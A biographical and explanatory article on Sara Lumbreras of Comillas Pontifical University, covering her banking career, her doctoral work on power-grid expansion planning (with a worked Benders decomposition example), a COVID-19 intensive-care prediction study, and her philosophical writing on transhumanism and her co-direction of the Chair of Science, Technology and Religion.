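# Sara Lumbreras: from power-systems engineering to philosophy of technology at Comillas

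## What is Sara Lumbreras's training and career?

Sara Lumbreras Sancho is an engineer at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid. In her research, she uses mathematical optimization and artificial intelligence to help plan electricity networks. She also writes on the philosophy of technology, mainly on what artificial intelligence and transhumanism (the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology) imply for our idea of a human being. She and Jaime Tatay direct the university's Chair of Science, Technology and Religion.

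Lumbreras came to writing about AI and human nature from engineering, by way of several years in banking, whereas many others who write on the subject come from philosophy or theology. She has a good deal of technical experience. AI and Faith's profile *Sara Lumbreras* gives her specialities as decision-making under uncertainty, decomposition methods (ways of splitting a problem too large to solve whole) and interpretable machine learning (models whose reasoning a person can follow). It doesn't list building large language models, so her career lends more weight to what she writes about handing decisions to algorithms than to anything she might write about the inner workings of a chatbot.

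### Comillas, ICAI and the IIT

Three institutions recur throughout her career. Comillas is a Jesuit university, and ICAI is its engineering school. Academic Positions' profile *Universidad Pontificia Comillas* traces ICAI's teaching back to 1908. The IIT (Instituto de Investigación Tecnológica) is the research institute inside ICAI where Lumbreras does her engineering research. It dates from 1984, according to IIT Comillas' presentation *Bienvenido al IIT*, and in 2023/24 it had 177 staff, 177 funded projects and a turnover of 8.2 million euros.

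The IIT is a non-profit institute funded essentially by projects contracted by companies, and many of its results are computer applications written to a client's specifications, according to IIT Comillas' *Description of IIT*. Its engineers therefore spend much of their time on clients' practical problems. The institute also belongs to a religious university. IIT Comillas' *Plan de Acción del IIT (2020-24)* lists the institute's primary aim, training new researchers, alongside university-wide strategic lines that include "Jesuit identity and mission".

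### From Comillas to the banks

Lumbreras's first degree, from Comillas, was that of *ingeniero industrial*, a broad Spanish engineering degree that covers mechanics, electricity and management and has no special tie to factories. The first dated entry in her career is a grant at the IIT in 2004–2005, followed by posts in finance, according to Universidad Pontificia Comillas' staff page *Lumbreras Sancho, Sara*.

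She first worked at Credit Suisse in Madrid, in 2005–2006. As a sales trader, she bought and sold Spanish shares for clients and obtained the licence that the Spanish electronic exchange requires of its traders. She also worked in equity research, where she built models to value the main Spanish electricity companies and worked out what the day's news meant for their share prices. This gave her an investor's view of the power industry before she wrote her thesis on power cables.

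From 2006 to 2010 she worked at JPMorgan in London, in two groups. One, the Currency Solutions Group, designed and executed structured products, which are contracts built from simpler ones so that the client's return depends on, for example, the movement of an exchange rate. Lumbreras produced ideas for institutional investors, companies and distributors around the world, and worked with the bank's quantitative analysts to extend what it could price and what risks it could manage. She also developed indices and algorithmic strategies, which follow fixed rules for buying and selling. One of her projects was called FX Long Short Forward Carry. A carry strategy generally borrows in currencies with low interest rates and lends in currencies with high ones, earning the difference as long as exchange rates do not move against it.

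In the Commodity Investments Group she did similar work, with raw materials instead of currencies. Her projects there included Commodity-IGAR and the JPM Commodity Curve Index Series. She was responsible for strategies from the first idea through to managing their risk once money was invested. Someone who designs an automatic rule and then has to manage its risks learns how models differ from reality in a way that someone who only publishes the rule may not.

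During the financial crisis, Lumbreras helped integrate Bear Stearns, the failing bank that JPMorgan bought in 2008, and helped manage the consequences of Lehman Brothers' collapse that September. She also sat on Women Connect, a company committee that drew up proposals for senior management and organized professional development activities for women at the bank.

Her short biographies usually mention five years in the private sector, with JPMorgan in brackets, and AI and Faith's version turns this into "a five-year tenure at JPMorgan". The dated entries list Credit Suisse from 2005 to 2006 and JPMorgan from 2006 to 2010. Five years is therefore about right for the two banks together, but it is right for JPMorgan alone only if one counts every calendar year from 2006 to 2010.

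### The doctorate

She then went back to Comillas. By 2011 she was publishing on the electrical design of offshore wind farms with Andrés Ramos Galán, the professor who supervised her doctorate. She wrote her thesis, *Decision support methods for large-scale flexible transmission expansion planning* (Lumbreras Sancho, 2014), in ICAI's doctoral programme in the modelling of engineering systems. Transmission expansion planning means deciding which high-voltage lines to add to a grid, and when, at the lowest total cost.

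Most of the thesis is about optimization, but one chapter uses a method from finance. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price. Part of its value is the gain from using it today (its intrinsic value), and the rest comes from the freedom to wait. A company or government considering a construction project has a similar choice, because it can build now or wait until it knows more. Economists put a price on this freedom with a method called real options valuation, which Lumbreras Sancho applied to power lines. She assigned yearly volatilities, as a trader would, and reported the intrinsic value, the option value and the probability of ending "in the money" (being worth using) for a set of candidate lines.

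The approach suits grid planning because a new line typically takes ten years from planning to full deployment, while some kinds of power plant need only one to three, so planners must commit money before knowing where the plants will be. Lumbreras presented the approach at the Norwegian School of Economics in June 2014, and the journal *Quantitative Finance* published it in 2016 in an article she wrote with Ramos and two others.

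She continued to do some academic work on finance after that. She belongs to the quantitative finance research group at Comillas, although most of her engineering papers are about energy. In 2011 and 2012 she co-wrote introductions to the currency market and to futures and options for *Anales de Mecánica y Electricidad*. According to IIT Comillas' list of her talks, she gave a seminar at the university in February 2014 titled "Quick guide to financial markets". In 2020 she co-wrote a paper with four others on risk in credit and equity markets during the subprime and sovereign-debt crises. She has also worked in a third field, health, and several of her papers from 2020 to 2022 use machine learning and automatic text analysis on patient records, mostly from people with COVID-19.

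### Present posts and accreditation

As of January 2026, Lumbreras held the rank of *propio agregado* in ICAI's Department of Industrial Organization. The rank belongs to Comillas's own scale and has no exact English equivalent, so her biographies use different titles for the same job. She is a "senior associate professor" in her AI and Faith biography, a "professor" in the University of Graz's biographical note *Sara Lumbreras*, and a *profesora titular* in the introductory paragraph of her Comillas page.

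She is deputy director for research results at the IIT. In 2023/24 the institute produced 135 papers in indexed journals and 17 completed doctoral theses, with another 86 theses under way.

ANECA, the Spanish agency that evaluates university teaching and research, certifies that an academic's record meets the standard for a given rank, but this national accreditation is not an appointment to a post. On 9 October 2018, Lumbreras obtained three accreditations for ranks below the senior ones: assistant professor, contracted doctor and private-university professor. She received accreditation as *profesora titular*, roughly associate professor, on 30 May 2023, and the highest accreditation, as *catedrático de universidad*, or full professor, on 18 June 2024.

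Accreditation does not come with a post, and at a state university the candidate still has to win a competition for a particular vacancy. In an ordinary case, recorded in the Spanish official gazette (BOE, *Resolución de 21 de noviembre de 2025, de la Universidad de Cantabria*, 2025), the University of Cantabria announced a post of *profesor titular* in June 2025, a panel judged the candidates and proposed one of them, and the rector made the appointment that November under the 2023 universities law. Lumbreras's accreditation makes her eligible to compete for a full professorship in the state system. Comillas is not a state university and has its own ranks, and her category there in January 2026 was still *propio agregado*.

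Lumbreras also has two *sexenios*, which are favourable official judgements on six years of an academic's research and are more informative about the research itself. They are for 2011–2016 and 2017–2022, the twelve years after she left JPMorgan, and both are in the field of communication, computing and electronic engineering. Her CV lists none in philosophy or theology, although she published regularly in both during those years. This doesn't count against the philosophical papers, since a researcher normally submits each six-year period in one field and an engineer will naturally choose engineering. But the *sexenios* recognise her work as an engineer, so they are not evidence for her arguments about the mind.

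### Teaching

According to the university, Lumbreras has taught at Comillas for fifteen years. Her formal area is statistics and operations research, which turns practical decisions, such as how to route trucks or which power stations to run tonight, into mathematical problems and solves them. Her courses include operations research and "Decision support models in the electric power industry", the closest to her own research. She also supervises final projects for the bachelor's degree and the master's in industrial engineering.

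The remaining courses fall well outside a typical engineering curriculum. One covers the ethics of applied research, another covers generative AI for productivity and creativity, and a third is titled "Challenges of the 21st century". She also teaches on the doctorate in business administration, which is meant largely for working managers. She seems to have been interested in older students for some time, since she gave a talk on strategies for teaching adults to the university's teaching-innovation group in February 2019.

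Judging by their titles, none of these courses is in philosophy or theology. Lumbreras teaches ethics as part of research practice, covering what an applied scientist owes to other people and, in a June 2024 talk to doctoral students of health and bioethics, how to use AI tools in a research project without misusing them. The generative AI course is about using the tools well. From the timetable alone, a student would take her for an engineer with a wide range and a practical interest in ethics, and might not learn that she had written a book against transhumanism.

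She also teaches AI to people who are not engineers. Between March 2023 and December 2024 she spoke at least five times on AI and complex decisions in a programme for the social and legal sciences at the Universidad Complutense, a large state university in Madrid. In December 2023 she explained to medical students how AI would change medicine. She has also taught her colleagues at the IIT, giving them an introduction to quantum computing in October 2024.

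### Fellowships, projects and publications

Outside the university, Lumbreras is a Marshall Memorial Fellow. The fellowship is a leadership programme of the German Marshall Fund of the United States, which promotes ties between Europe and North America. In October 2019 she spoke at a Fund event in Madrid on innovation in the European Union. She has also been a Global Shaper, a member of the World Economic Forum's network for young people, and was speaking publicly as one by 2015.

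Lumbreras directs the Celeratón, a research marathon that brings together people from different disciplines. Comillas organizes it with the Rafael del Pino, Celera and Pons foundations. At the January 2017 event, she gave a seminar on why interdisciplinary research matters. She is also an editor of the interdisciplinary journal *Microespacios de investigación*.

Her biographies consistently report that she has directed or taken part in more than twenty projects with companies and public institutions, including the European Commission and the Inter-American Development Bank, but they give different totals for her publications. In January 2026, her page at Universidad Pontificia Comillas still gave a total of "more than fifty" academic publications. AI and Faith, which she joined as an adviser in January 2025, and the undated note from Graz both give over seventy. The lower figure is almost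 certainly older, because the selected publications on the Comillas page stop at June 2022 and already include roughly seventy articles, chapters and conference papers, not counting her many pieces for newspapers and magazines.

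## What does the engineering research do, and how does it work?

Most of Lumbreras's engineering research concerns decisions with too many possible answers to check one by one. Her main example is transmission expansion planning, the subject of her thesis. According to Lumbreras Sancho, Europe's transmission operators budgeted about €104 billion for their grids between 2012 and 2022, and the equipment can last forty years.

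### Why planning a grid is hard

A planner must build each candidate line in full or not at all, so every extra candidate doubles the number of possible plans. Ten candidates allow 1,024 plans, and thirty allow more than a billion. The planner also can't judge the lines separately. Two lines that form one long route may be worth little until both exist, and building two lines that relieve the same bottleneck may be wasteful even if each looks good alone.

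The physics makes this worse because power divides among all the available paths according to Kirchhoff's laws, rather than following a route that an operator picks. A new line therefore changes the flows on neighbouring lines. The thesis models these flows with a "DC power flow", a linear approximation to the behaviour of alternating current, and leaves finer questions such as voltage stability to later checks. If a plan fails a check, the planner adds a constraint and solves the whole problem again, so a method has to be fast enough to run many times.

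Planners also have to account for an uncertain future. Demand, wind and rainfall vary all the time, and planners can estimate their probabilities from past records. The location of new power stations and the price of fuel in twenty years are harder to estimate, because they are one-time outcomes and the past is a poor guide to them, so planners rely on scenarios that experts write. Equipment can also fail. Even a planner who considers only one failure at a time, as the thesis does, needs a separate scenario for each component that might break, and has to combine it with each level of wind and demand.

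### What the planner minimises

Leaving aside the timing of each investment, the problem in symbols is:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + Σₛ pₛQₛ(x), where every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

The first sum is the investment cost. Line i costs cᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the planner builds it and 0 if not. The second sum is the expected operating cost. Scenario s has probability pₛ, and Qₛ(x) is the lowest cost of running the system in that scenario with the chosen lines. Qₛ(x) includes the cost of generating power and a penalty for unmet demand, because without the penalty the cheapest plan would be to build nothing and supply no power.

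### Benders decomposition, step by step

Benders decomposition splits this problem in two. In the investment problem, the planner chooses the lines using only an estimate of the operating cost, θ. In the operating problem, the planner takes those lines as fixed and calculates what running the system would cost. The solution also shows how much money a little more capacity on each line would save. The planner adds this information to the investment problem as a "cut", an inequality that θ must satisfy from then on, and solves the two problems in turn until the estimated and calculated operating costs agree.

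A hypothetical town needs 100 MW of power. Remote power costs €20/MWh and local power €50/MWh, but the existing lines can bring in only 40 MW. Line A would add 30 MW for €600 an hour, and line B would add 40 MW for €1,000 an hour. These hourly figures spread each line's construction cost over its life. The variable a is 1 if the planner builds A and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for B.

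At the start, the investment problem contains no information about operating costs, so its cheapest solution is to build nothing. The operating problem shows what that means: 40 MW of remote power and 60 MW of local power, for 40 × 20 + 60 × 50 = €3,800 an hour. Each extra megawatt of line capacity would replace local power with remote power and save €30. On that basis A would save €900 and B €1,200, which gives the first cut:

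θ ≥ 3800 − 900a − 1200b

The investment problem now minimises 600a + 1000b + θ. Building both lines looks best, at €1,600 for the lines and an estimated €1,700 for operation, or €3,300 in total. The operating estimate is too low, because the two lines would raise capacity to 110 MW and the town can use only 100 MW. Operation would actually cost 100 × 20 = €2,000, bringing the total to €3,600. Adding more capacity would save nothing, so the second cut is θ ≥ 2000.

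With both cuts in place, the estimated cost is €3,500 for building A alone, €3,600 for building either B alone or both lines, and still €3,800 for building nothing. Solving the operating problem for A also gives €3,500, made up of €2,900 for 70 MW of remote power and 30 MW of local power, plus €600 for the line. The calculation stops because the estimate now equals the true cost.

The cuts never overstate the operating cost, because each additional megawatt of capacity saves at most as much as the one before. The minimum cost in the investment problem is therefore a lower bound, and no plan can cost less. After solving the operating problem for a plan, the planner knows its total cost, which is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost because the plan could be built. When the two bounds meet, the planner has proved that the plan is the best one. In practice, planners stop when the gap is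 small enough, and most tests in the thesis use a limit of 0.1%.

With two candidate lines, comparing the four plans directly would be quicker. The method becomes useful when there are hundreds of candidates and many scenarios. Once the lines are fixed, a computer can solve each scenario separately, even on different processors at once. Each scenario is an ordinary linear problem because the yes-or-no choices all stay in the investment problem.

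### Making the method faster

The investment problem also takes up most of the computing time. In tests on two standard networks, with 46 and 87 nodes (points where lines meet), Lumbreras Sancho found that the operating problem took less than 12% of the total. Speeding it up would save little time, so she and Andrés Ramos, her doctoral supervisor, worked on the investment problem.

Their own technique, called "semi-relaxed cuts", works because any proposed set of lines yields a valid cut, even an impossible set that includes half a line. The solver first allows fractions of lines, which makes the investment problem far easier. It then requires a yes-or-no decision on one line at a time, starting with the line whose value is closest to 0 or 1. The technique reduced computing time by 32% on the 46-node network, 39% on the same network with 100 demand scenarios, and 55% on the 87-node network.

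Other techniques sometimes did better than semi-relaxed cuts. Solving the investment problem only approximately reduced the time on the 87-node network by 71% at the best setting, though another setting saved just 3% on the smaller network. Temporarily capping total investment saved up to 63%, but one choice of cap made the calculation take almost four times as long in the 100-scenario test. Semi-relaxed cuts have the advantage that they helped in all three tests, although three tests on fairly small networks are not many. Lumbreras and Ramos published a journal article on accelerating Benders decomposition in 2016.

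### Offshore wind farms

An offshore wind farm needs its own small grid to gather power from the turbines and bring it ashore. This grid accounts for around 20% of the farm's cost. Designers often pick a standard pattern, such as rows of turbines that each share a cable, but the best design may mix patterns and may not be symmetrical. Lumbreras and Ramos published a method for finding the best design in 2013. According to the thesis, this was, to their knowledge, the first published use of decomposition for this problem.

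They tested it on Barrow, a British wind farm that opened in 2006. The model kept the turbines where they were and chose new cables and transformers. Its layout used expensive high-capacity cable on four links instead of ten, and two 60 MVA transformers instead of one 120 MVA transformer, so that one failure would not cut off the whole farm. The total annual cost fell from €2.28 million to €2.24 million, or 1.8%. Over the life of the farm, this would have saved about €800,000, roughly half of it in construction.

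The saving in computing time was much larger. Solving the Barrow problem as a single problem took 14,056 seconds, or almost four hours. The fastest version of Benders decomposition, which put the scenario without failures directly into the investment problem, took 124 seconds. The speed is the stronger result. The cost saving is modest and relies on the model's own estimate of what the real layout costs, and Lumbreras Sancho warns that the case studies in the thesis only illustrate the methods.

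Failures matter more at sea than on land, because a repair needs a specialised ship and crew, and bad weather can delay it for months. Modelling them also adds computation, because a conventional model contains a failure scenario for every cable the designer might install, although the finished farm will use only a few of them. "Progressive contingency incorporation", which Lumbreras published with Ramos and S. Cerisola in 2013, leaves out most of these scenarios. The solver first finds the best design as if no new equipment could fail. It then adds the failures of the equipment in that design and solves the problem again. If the new design contains different cables, the solver adds their failures too and repeats the process. It stops when the model includes the failure of every component in the current design.

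This finds the best design overall, even though the model is incomplete, as long as a failure never makes the system cheaper to run. Leaving failures out can then only make a design look cheaper than it is, so no design can truly cost less than the incomplete model's lowest cost. The failure of a cable that isn't installed changes nothing, so the final design's cost in the model is already its true cost.

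In one test with 320 yes-or-no choices, where the best design used 15 of the available components, the solving time fell from over ten hours (36,978 seconds) to about seven minutes (406 seconds). On a small, highly symmetrical farm, the saving was only 30%. The solver reached the lowest cost in the fifth round, then used two more rounds to check layouts that cost the same. A farm of 75 turbines was too large for the computer to solve as a single problem, but combining this method with Benders decomposition solved it in 225 seconds.

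### Which lines to consider

All of this assumes that there is already a list of candidate lines. Traditionally the national grid operator drew it up from experience, but no operator knows the whole of Europe's grid equally well, and a good line missing from the list cannot appear in the plan. In 2014 Lumbreras, Ramos and P. Sánchez published a method that makes the list automatically. For each possible line, it multiplies the difference in electricity price between the two ends by the power the line could carry. This gives an optimistic estimate of what the line would save, and the line becomes a candidate if the estimate at least covers its cost.

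They tried this on a model of the Spanish grid with 1,084 nodes. To strain the grid, they reduced the capacity of every line by 35% and added 15 GW of renewable power from North Africa, which entered at Tarifa and left for the rest of Europe through Barcelona and Bilbao. Connecting every pair of nodes with every type of cable gave 1.7 million possible lines. The screening took 6.6 seconds and kept 4,447 of them. A further filter temporarily set aside all but 88 of those, which reduced the time needed to find the best plan from 14,923 seconds to 5,860. The best plan included 71 new lines.

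The final calculation put all 4,447 candidates back, so the filter did not affect the quality of the plan. The screening is less certain because it evaluates lines one at a time, and some lines may become worthwhile only after another has been built. The procedure therefore repeats the search after each solution until no new candidates appear.

Another drawback of automatic selection is that a formula picks 4,447 lines without showing what each is for, which an engineer proposing a line would know. The thesis recovers some of this knowledge by adding one line to the model and checking whether the flow on another rises or falls. The two lines are complements if it rises and substitutes if it falls. In the Spanish case, this method found 16 pairs of complements and 163 pairs of substitutes. It also showed that four stretches of line with no visible connection between them formed a single corridor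 from south to north.

The scenarios may also be wrong, and a plan that fits a handful of them perfectly may fit the real future badly. Lumbreras, V. DeMiguel and Ramos addressed this with shrinkage, a technique from statistics that limits how far the plan may depart from a safe benchmark, in this case the best plan for the average scenario. They made plans for the Spanish grid from five scenarios at a time, drawn from a set of 100. With the best limit, the average cost over scenarios not used to make the plan fell from €11,300 million to €10,600 million, about 6%. The tightest limits instead raised it slightly, to €11,400 million, so the benefit depends on choosing the limit well.

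### openTEPES

Comillas built several of these ideas into TEPES, a commercial planning model. Projects that used it included Desertec, a proposal to generate renewable power in and around the Sahara and send part of it to Europe. In *OpenTEPES*, Ramos, Quispe and Lumbreras (2022) presented an open-source successor that plans power stations as well as lines. They argue that general energy models treat the grid too crudely. Such models usually limit how much power can pass between two regions, ignore Kirchhoff's laws and allow fractions of a line. The models that represented the grid better were proprietary, so only specialists had access to them.

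openTEPES combines whole lines with a DC power flow. Its licence requires future versions to stay open as well. By default it runs on Gurobi, a commercial solver, but users can switch to a free one. The software has grown since the article came out. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a tool for planning 10 to 20 years ahead that also covers storage, hydrogen and heat. According to the same page, Spain's ministry for the ecological transition used it to analyse the electricity sector for the September 2024 update of the national energy and climate plan. Of all the work described here, this has the clearest link to public policy.

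The program seems to be mainly the work of Ramos, Erik Alvarez (the Quispe of the article) and Francisco Labora. The Openmod Initiative, which catalogues open energy models, credits the software to these three and lists Ramos as the contact. Lumbreras's contribution is easier to see in the article and in the planning methods she developed for TEPES. She is the article's corresponding author, though Ramos is listed first. Ramos is also a co-author of all the other grid papers discussed here. Those papers were joint work from the start, and the thesis does not divide the credit between Lumbreras and Ramos.

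### Predicting intensive-care admission

*Clinical Characteristics and Prognostic Factors for Intensive Care Unit Admission* (Izquierdo, Ancochea and Soriano, 2020) is an example of the kind of medical research Lumbreras has done, although she is not one of its three named authors. The study began with the records of 1,364,924 people in the Spanish region of Castilla-La Mancha, from 1 January to 29 March 2020. Much of the useful information was in doctors' free-text notes. Software from the company Savana picked out symptoms and diagnoses, and used neural networks to tell whether the doctor had recorded a condition as present, absent or only suspected. This identified 10,504 patients with COVID-19, of whom 83 went into intensive care.

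The researchers built a decision tree to predict who would be admitted. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. At each step, the tree splits the patients to separate the two outcomes as cleanly as possible. Entropy measures how mixed a group is, from zero when everyone had the same outcome to one when the group divides evenly. The researchers used 900 hospital patients, 630 to build the tree and 270 to test it.

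The most important variables were age, temperature and rapid breathing, defined as more than 20 breaths a minute. None of the 145 patients who were under 56, breathed normally and had a temperature below 39 °C went into intensive care. Nor did any of the 18 patients who were under 56 and breathed normally but had a higher temperature and no crackling in their lungs. Patients between 40 and 79 were likely to go into intensive care if they were breathing fast and had delayed going to the emergency department after seeing their family doctor.

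The tree's accuracy was 0.68, and its recall, the share of intensive-care patients that it identified, was 0.71. Only 48 of the 630 patients used to build the tree went into intensive care, so predicting that nobody would go would have been more accurate, at 92%. But that rule would have missed all 48, so Izquierdo and colleagues gave extra weight to the smaller group. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk, was 0.76. This is informative, but too low for a hospital to rely on the tree alone.

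The study's stated aim was to make a prediction from a few variables that are easy to obtain, and a tree suits that aim well. A doctor can take a temperature, count breaths, follow the branches and notice when a patient has a condition that the tree leaves out. These practical advantages are separate from the ethical case for transparent algorithms, and they apply only to the last step, because neural networks had already helped to process the notes. The study does not compare the tree with a black box, a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

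Because the tree is readable, it is also easier to see that it predicts who was admitted to intensive care, not who needed it. The researchers counted patients who died without entering intensive care as "not admitted", like those who recovered and went home. The upper age limit of 79 may therefore partly reflect whom doctors chose to admit while hospitals were close to collapse, and a hospital that used the tree to allocate beds could repeat those choices.

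## How did the philosophical work begin, and what is the role at the Chair?

The dates of Lumbreras's publications suggest that she worked on philosophy from the start of her research career. The earliest paper that Universidad Pontificia Comillas lists for her is "Space and time ontology: new models for new physics", six pages in the philosophy journal *Pensamiento* in October 2009. Ontology is the study of what exists and what kind of thing it is. Lumbreras was working at JPMorgan at the time, and her first listed paper on wind farms, for a conference in Trondheim, dates from 2011.

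Lumbreras clearly began writing philosophy before she was an established engineer, though she already had an engineering degree and had held a grant at the IIT. The university's list of her publications is a selection, so she may have published something earlier in either field, and one six-page article is too little to count as a research programme.

### A fellowship around 2005

Her interest seems to predate her time at the banks. In their speech for the Chair's twentieth anniversary, *En el XX Aniversario de la Cátedra CTR*, Lumbreras and Tatay (2023) thanked the Jesuit Javier Monserrat, one of its founders, who studied theories of consciousness. Lumbreras recalled that she had been Monserrat's fellow "back in 2005", when he was encouraging engineers about to graduate to look beyond electronics and power systems. She therefore came into contact with the Chair's founders around the time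 she held her grant at the IIT. The date is approximate, since she was speaking eighteen years later and her CV mentions only the IIT grant. She does not say why she accepted Monserrat's encouragement.

The Chair was working on evolution at the time. Metanexus' *Cátedra Ciencia Technología y Religión LSI* describes a local group there that studied human evolution and its theological implications, including the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who tried to reconcile evolution with Christianity. Lumbreras's second listed philosophical paper, from October 2011, was "Creativity as a biological evolution enhancer and its relationship to language and consciousness". Its title combines the group's subject with Monserrat's, but doesn't show that the paper came out of the group.

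### From Kurzweil to transhumanism

Her CV then lists no philosophical papers until late 2015, a gap that covers most of her doctorate. Her philosophical talks resumed slightly earlier, in February 2015, the year after her thesis, when she spoke at a Chair event about the techno-optimism of Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil is an American inventor who predicts a "singularity", when machine intelligence will far exceed ours and technology will change too fast for us to follow. The Instituto de Investigación Tecnológica's list of her talks begins in July 2012, and the talks before this one are all about optimization, electricity grids or finance.

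She published two more papers in *Pensamiento* that December. One was about how information technology affects human thinking. In the other, she and three co-authors used quantitative evidence to examine whether the sciences are converging. From then on she worked steadily in both fields. For 2017 her CV lists five academic pieces on philosophical or theological subjects and five in engineering and operations research.

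Several of Lumbreras's philosophical pieces started as talks. She spoke in Rome in May 2016 on whether humans will always be special, and the journal *Antonianum* published her article on the subject in September 2017. In February 2017 she took part in a Chair round table on technocracy, or rule by technical experts, including engineers, under the title "An engineer at the technocracy". Her chapter on engineering and technocracy came out in 2018.

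Transhumanism became her main subject around 2019. In May 2019, she gave a plenary lecture on robotics and cyborgs at the Chair's international congress on transhumanism. In *Robótica y cyborgs* (Lumbreras Sancho, 2022), an article with the same main title as the lecture, she argues that one of the movement's chief problems is its picture of the human being, which strips the body of its dignity and leaves out the spirit. For example, she writes that transhumanists would rather leave gestation to a machine, whereas she sees pregnancy as an act of love that affects a person's whole life.

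She has also talked to the people she criticizes. In 2019, according to her CV, she interviewed the designer Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a transhumanist manifesto in 1982 and at the time of the interview ran Humanity+, an international transhumanist association. The interview's title, *El posthumano podría ser más refinado emocionalmente que las personas actuales*, gives Vita-More's view that a posthuman might be more emotionally refined than people are today. Lumbreras published her book against transhumanism in 2020, and in January 2022 she joined a round table that Humanity+ organized.

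In December 2019 she gave a talk at the Chair titled "Science is not objective". Three months later she published an article with a milder title, "Objectivity, epistemic humility and responsible science". Epistemic humility means admitting the limits of what one knows. Despite its title, the talk was probably not an attack on science, since she later called science "humanity's fundamental window to understanding the world".

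### The Chair and its history

The Jesuit Javier Leach, a mathematician and theologian, started the Chair in 2003 with Monserrat and Camino Cañón, who worked in mathematics and philosophy. Lumbreras and Tatay describe its purpose as promoting research and training on the questions that science and technology raise for moral and religious traditions, and giving the public a place to discuss them. The Chair belongs to the engineering school, which is unusual for a body concerned with religion, and draws collaborators from many other fields.

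Outside money helped the Chair grow. The Templeton Foundation, an American funder of research on science and religion, paid for the Sophia Iberia project, which allowed the Chair to hold several conferences at Comillas between 2007 and 2010. Later projects included one on ecology and "Human Nature 2.0", on how new technologies change our understanding of ourselves. Lumbreras spoke at the Human Nature 2.0 symposium in February 2016 and co-wrote a short piece of the same name for *Pensamiento* in 2017.

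Cañón led the team from 2010 until she retired in 2014. Ángela Jiménez also headed the Chair, and José Manuel Caamaño was the last director before Lumbreras and Tatay. During Caamaño's tenure, the evolutionary biologist Francisco J. Ayala and his wife, Hana, became the Chair's patrons. Ayala, who died in March 2023, had studied theology as well as biology. He campaigned against creationism and held that evolution and religious belief are compatible, so his name suits the Chair's purpose.

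### When Lumbreras became co-director

Lumbreras was co-director of the Chair with Jaime Tatay by 4 July 2023, according to Universidad Pontificia Comillas' *Twenty years of science, technology and religion* (2023). A biographical note for a lecture series in October 2022, *Ciclo Un futuro humano* (2022), lists her as a board member but not as a director. If that note was up to date, she became co-director within the next nine months, but biographical notes often lag, so the appointment could be somewhat earlier. Her CV also lists membership of the Chair's council, without a date. She had already been speaking at the Chair's events since 2015, and she chaired a round table for it in October 2016.

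Tatay, a Jesuit and co-director of the Chair, trained as an engineer, as Lumbreras did. His field was forestry, and he later took a doctorate in theology. Universidad Pontificia Comillas' *Nature conservation and dynamics of the sacred* lists his fields as environmental ethics, sustainability and the Church's social teaching. In November 2024 he became a vice-rector, responsible for the university's identity and mission and for its students and alumni, according to Tatay Nieto's *Acto de toma de posesión del equipo de dirección* (2024).

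### Seminars, journals and a medal

Much of the Chair's work takes place in seminars, where members hear from experts, debate the question and then write up the results. Several of Lumbreras's papers came about this way. More than 35 people from different professions attended the sixth interdisciplinary seminar, on healing and salvation, in December 2022, as Marta Medina reported in FronterasCTR. The seventh took place at the engineering school on 14 December 2023, according to Fundación Pablo VI. The directors had promised a discussion of AI that month based on "multiple intelligences", the idea that intelligence is several different abilities, and they wanted to include spiritual, inner and theological intelligence. Counting more abilities as intelligence means a machine has to do more before it matches a person.

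Lumbreras and Tatay also direct *FronterasCTR*, the Chair's online magazine. Its archive for September 2016 to November 2024 contains about 345 articles. The magazine published around forty articles in most full years and 59 in 2023. Articles can belong to more than one subject category. The largest category by far is the relation between science and religion, with 148 articles. Neuroscience, transhumanism and posthumanism, the category closest to Lumbreras's own writing, has 54.

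The Chair uses *Razón y Fe* ("Reason and Faith"), a journal dating from 1901, for academic articles. The Jesuits' Spanish province handed management of the journal to Comillas in October 2018 but kept ownership, according to Razón y Fe (2025). Lumbreras is on the editorial board, and Monserrat and Cañón, two of the Chair's founders, are on the scientific committee. The issue for the second half of 2025 included an article on generative AI and Plato's cave by an IIT researcher, Eduardo C. Garrido-Merchán, and another on whether a Christian transhumanism is possible.

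Lumbreras has published a good part of her philosophical work in *Razón y Fe* and *Pensamiento*, two journals of her own university, Comillas. She has also published elsewhere, in the journals *Religions* and *Information* and in two Springer volumes on science and theology.

The Chair also has a book collection with the publisher Sal Terrae, which had reached 29 titles by July 2023. The directors call it the only collection on science and religion in Spanish.

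In March 2024 the Chair began awarding a medal in Ayala's name for building bridges between disciplines and nations. The first recipients were Camilo Cela Conde, Diego Bermejo and Robert M. Hauser, the executive officer of the American Philosophical Society. Universidad Pontificia Comillas' *Redefining the frontiers of knowledge* (2024) describes all three as close collaborators of Ayala. The 2025 medal went to Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, Mexico's science secretary, whom Tatay called an intellectual disciple of Ayala.

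The 2026 award went to the Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion at the University of Oxford, the first institution to receive it, for more than three decades of research on science, philosophy and theology. Universidad Pontificia Comillas announced the award on 7 July in *The Ian Ramsey Centre, winner of the 2026 Ayala Prize* (2026) and set the award events for 1 and 2 October. Lumbreras and Tatay appear in the announcement's photograph with Mark Harris and Lyndon Drake of the centre.

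### The programme of March 2024

Lumbreras gave her fullest account of what she wants the Chair to do in a speech in March 2024, on what would have been Ayala's ninetieth birthday. She begins *Legacy and New Horizons* (Lumbreras Sancho, 2024) by saying that science is our main way of understanding the world but can't give human experience the meaning that people intensely need. She follows Ayala in treating science and religion as independent domains, two ways of looking at the same world, and makes dialogue between them the Chair's basic objective.

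Lumbreras argues that science and technology need an ethical framework because they aren't neutral. She calls them "products of freedom", since people choose what to build, and says they involve intentions from beginning to end. She cites Ayala's efforts to reserve part of the human genome project's budget for research on ethics, first 3% and then, by her account, 6%.

It is less clear how independent the two domains are supposed to be. In a 2023 tribute to Ayala, Lumbreras and Tatay called for the "integration" of science and religion, a stronger aim than dialogue. Two independent domains can inform each other, as when a biologist tells an ethicist what gene editing can do. Integration suggests a single account in which a discovery in one domain might require a change in the other. The speech takes the weaker position, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require theologians to settle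 questions in biology or biologists to settle questions in theology.

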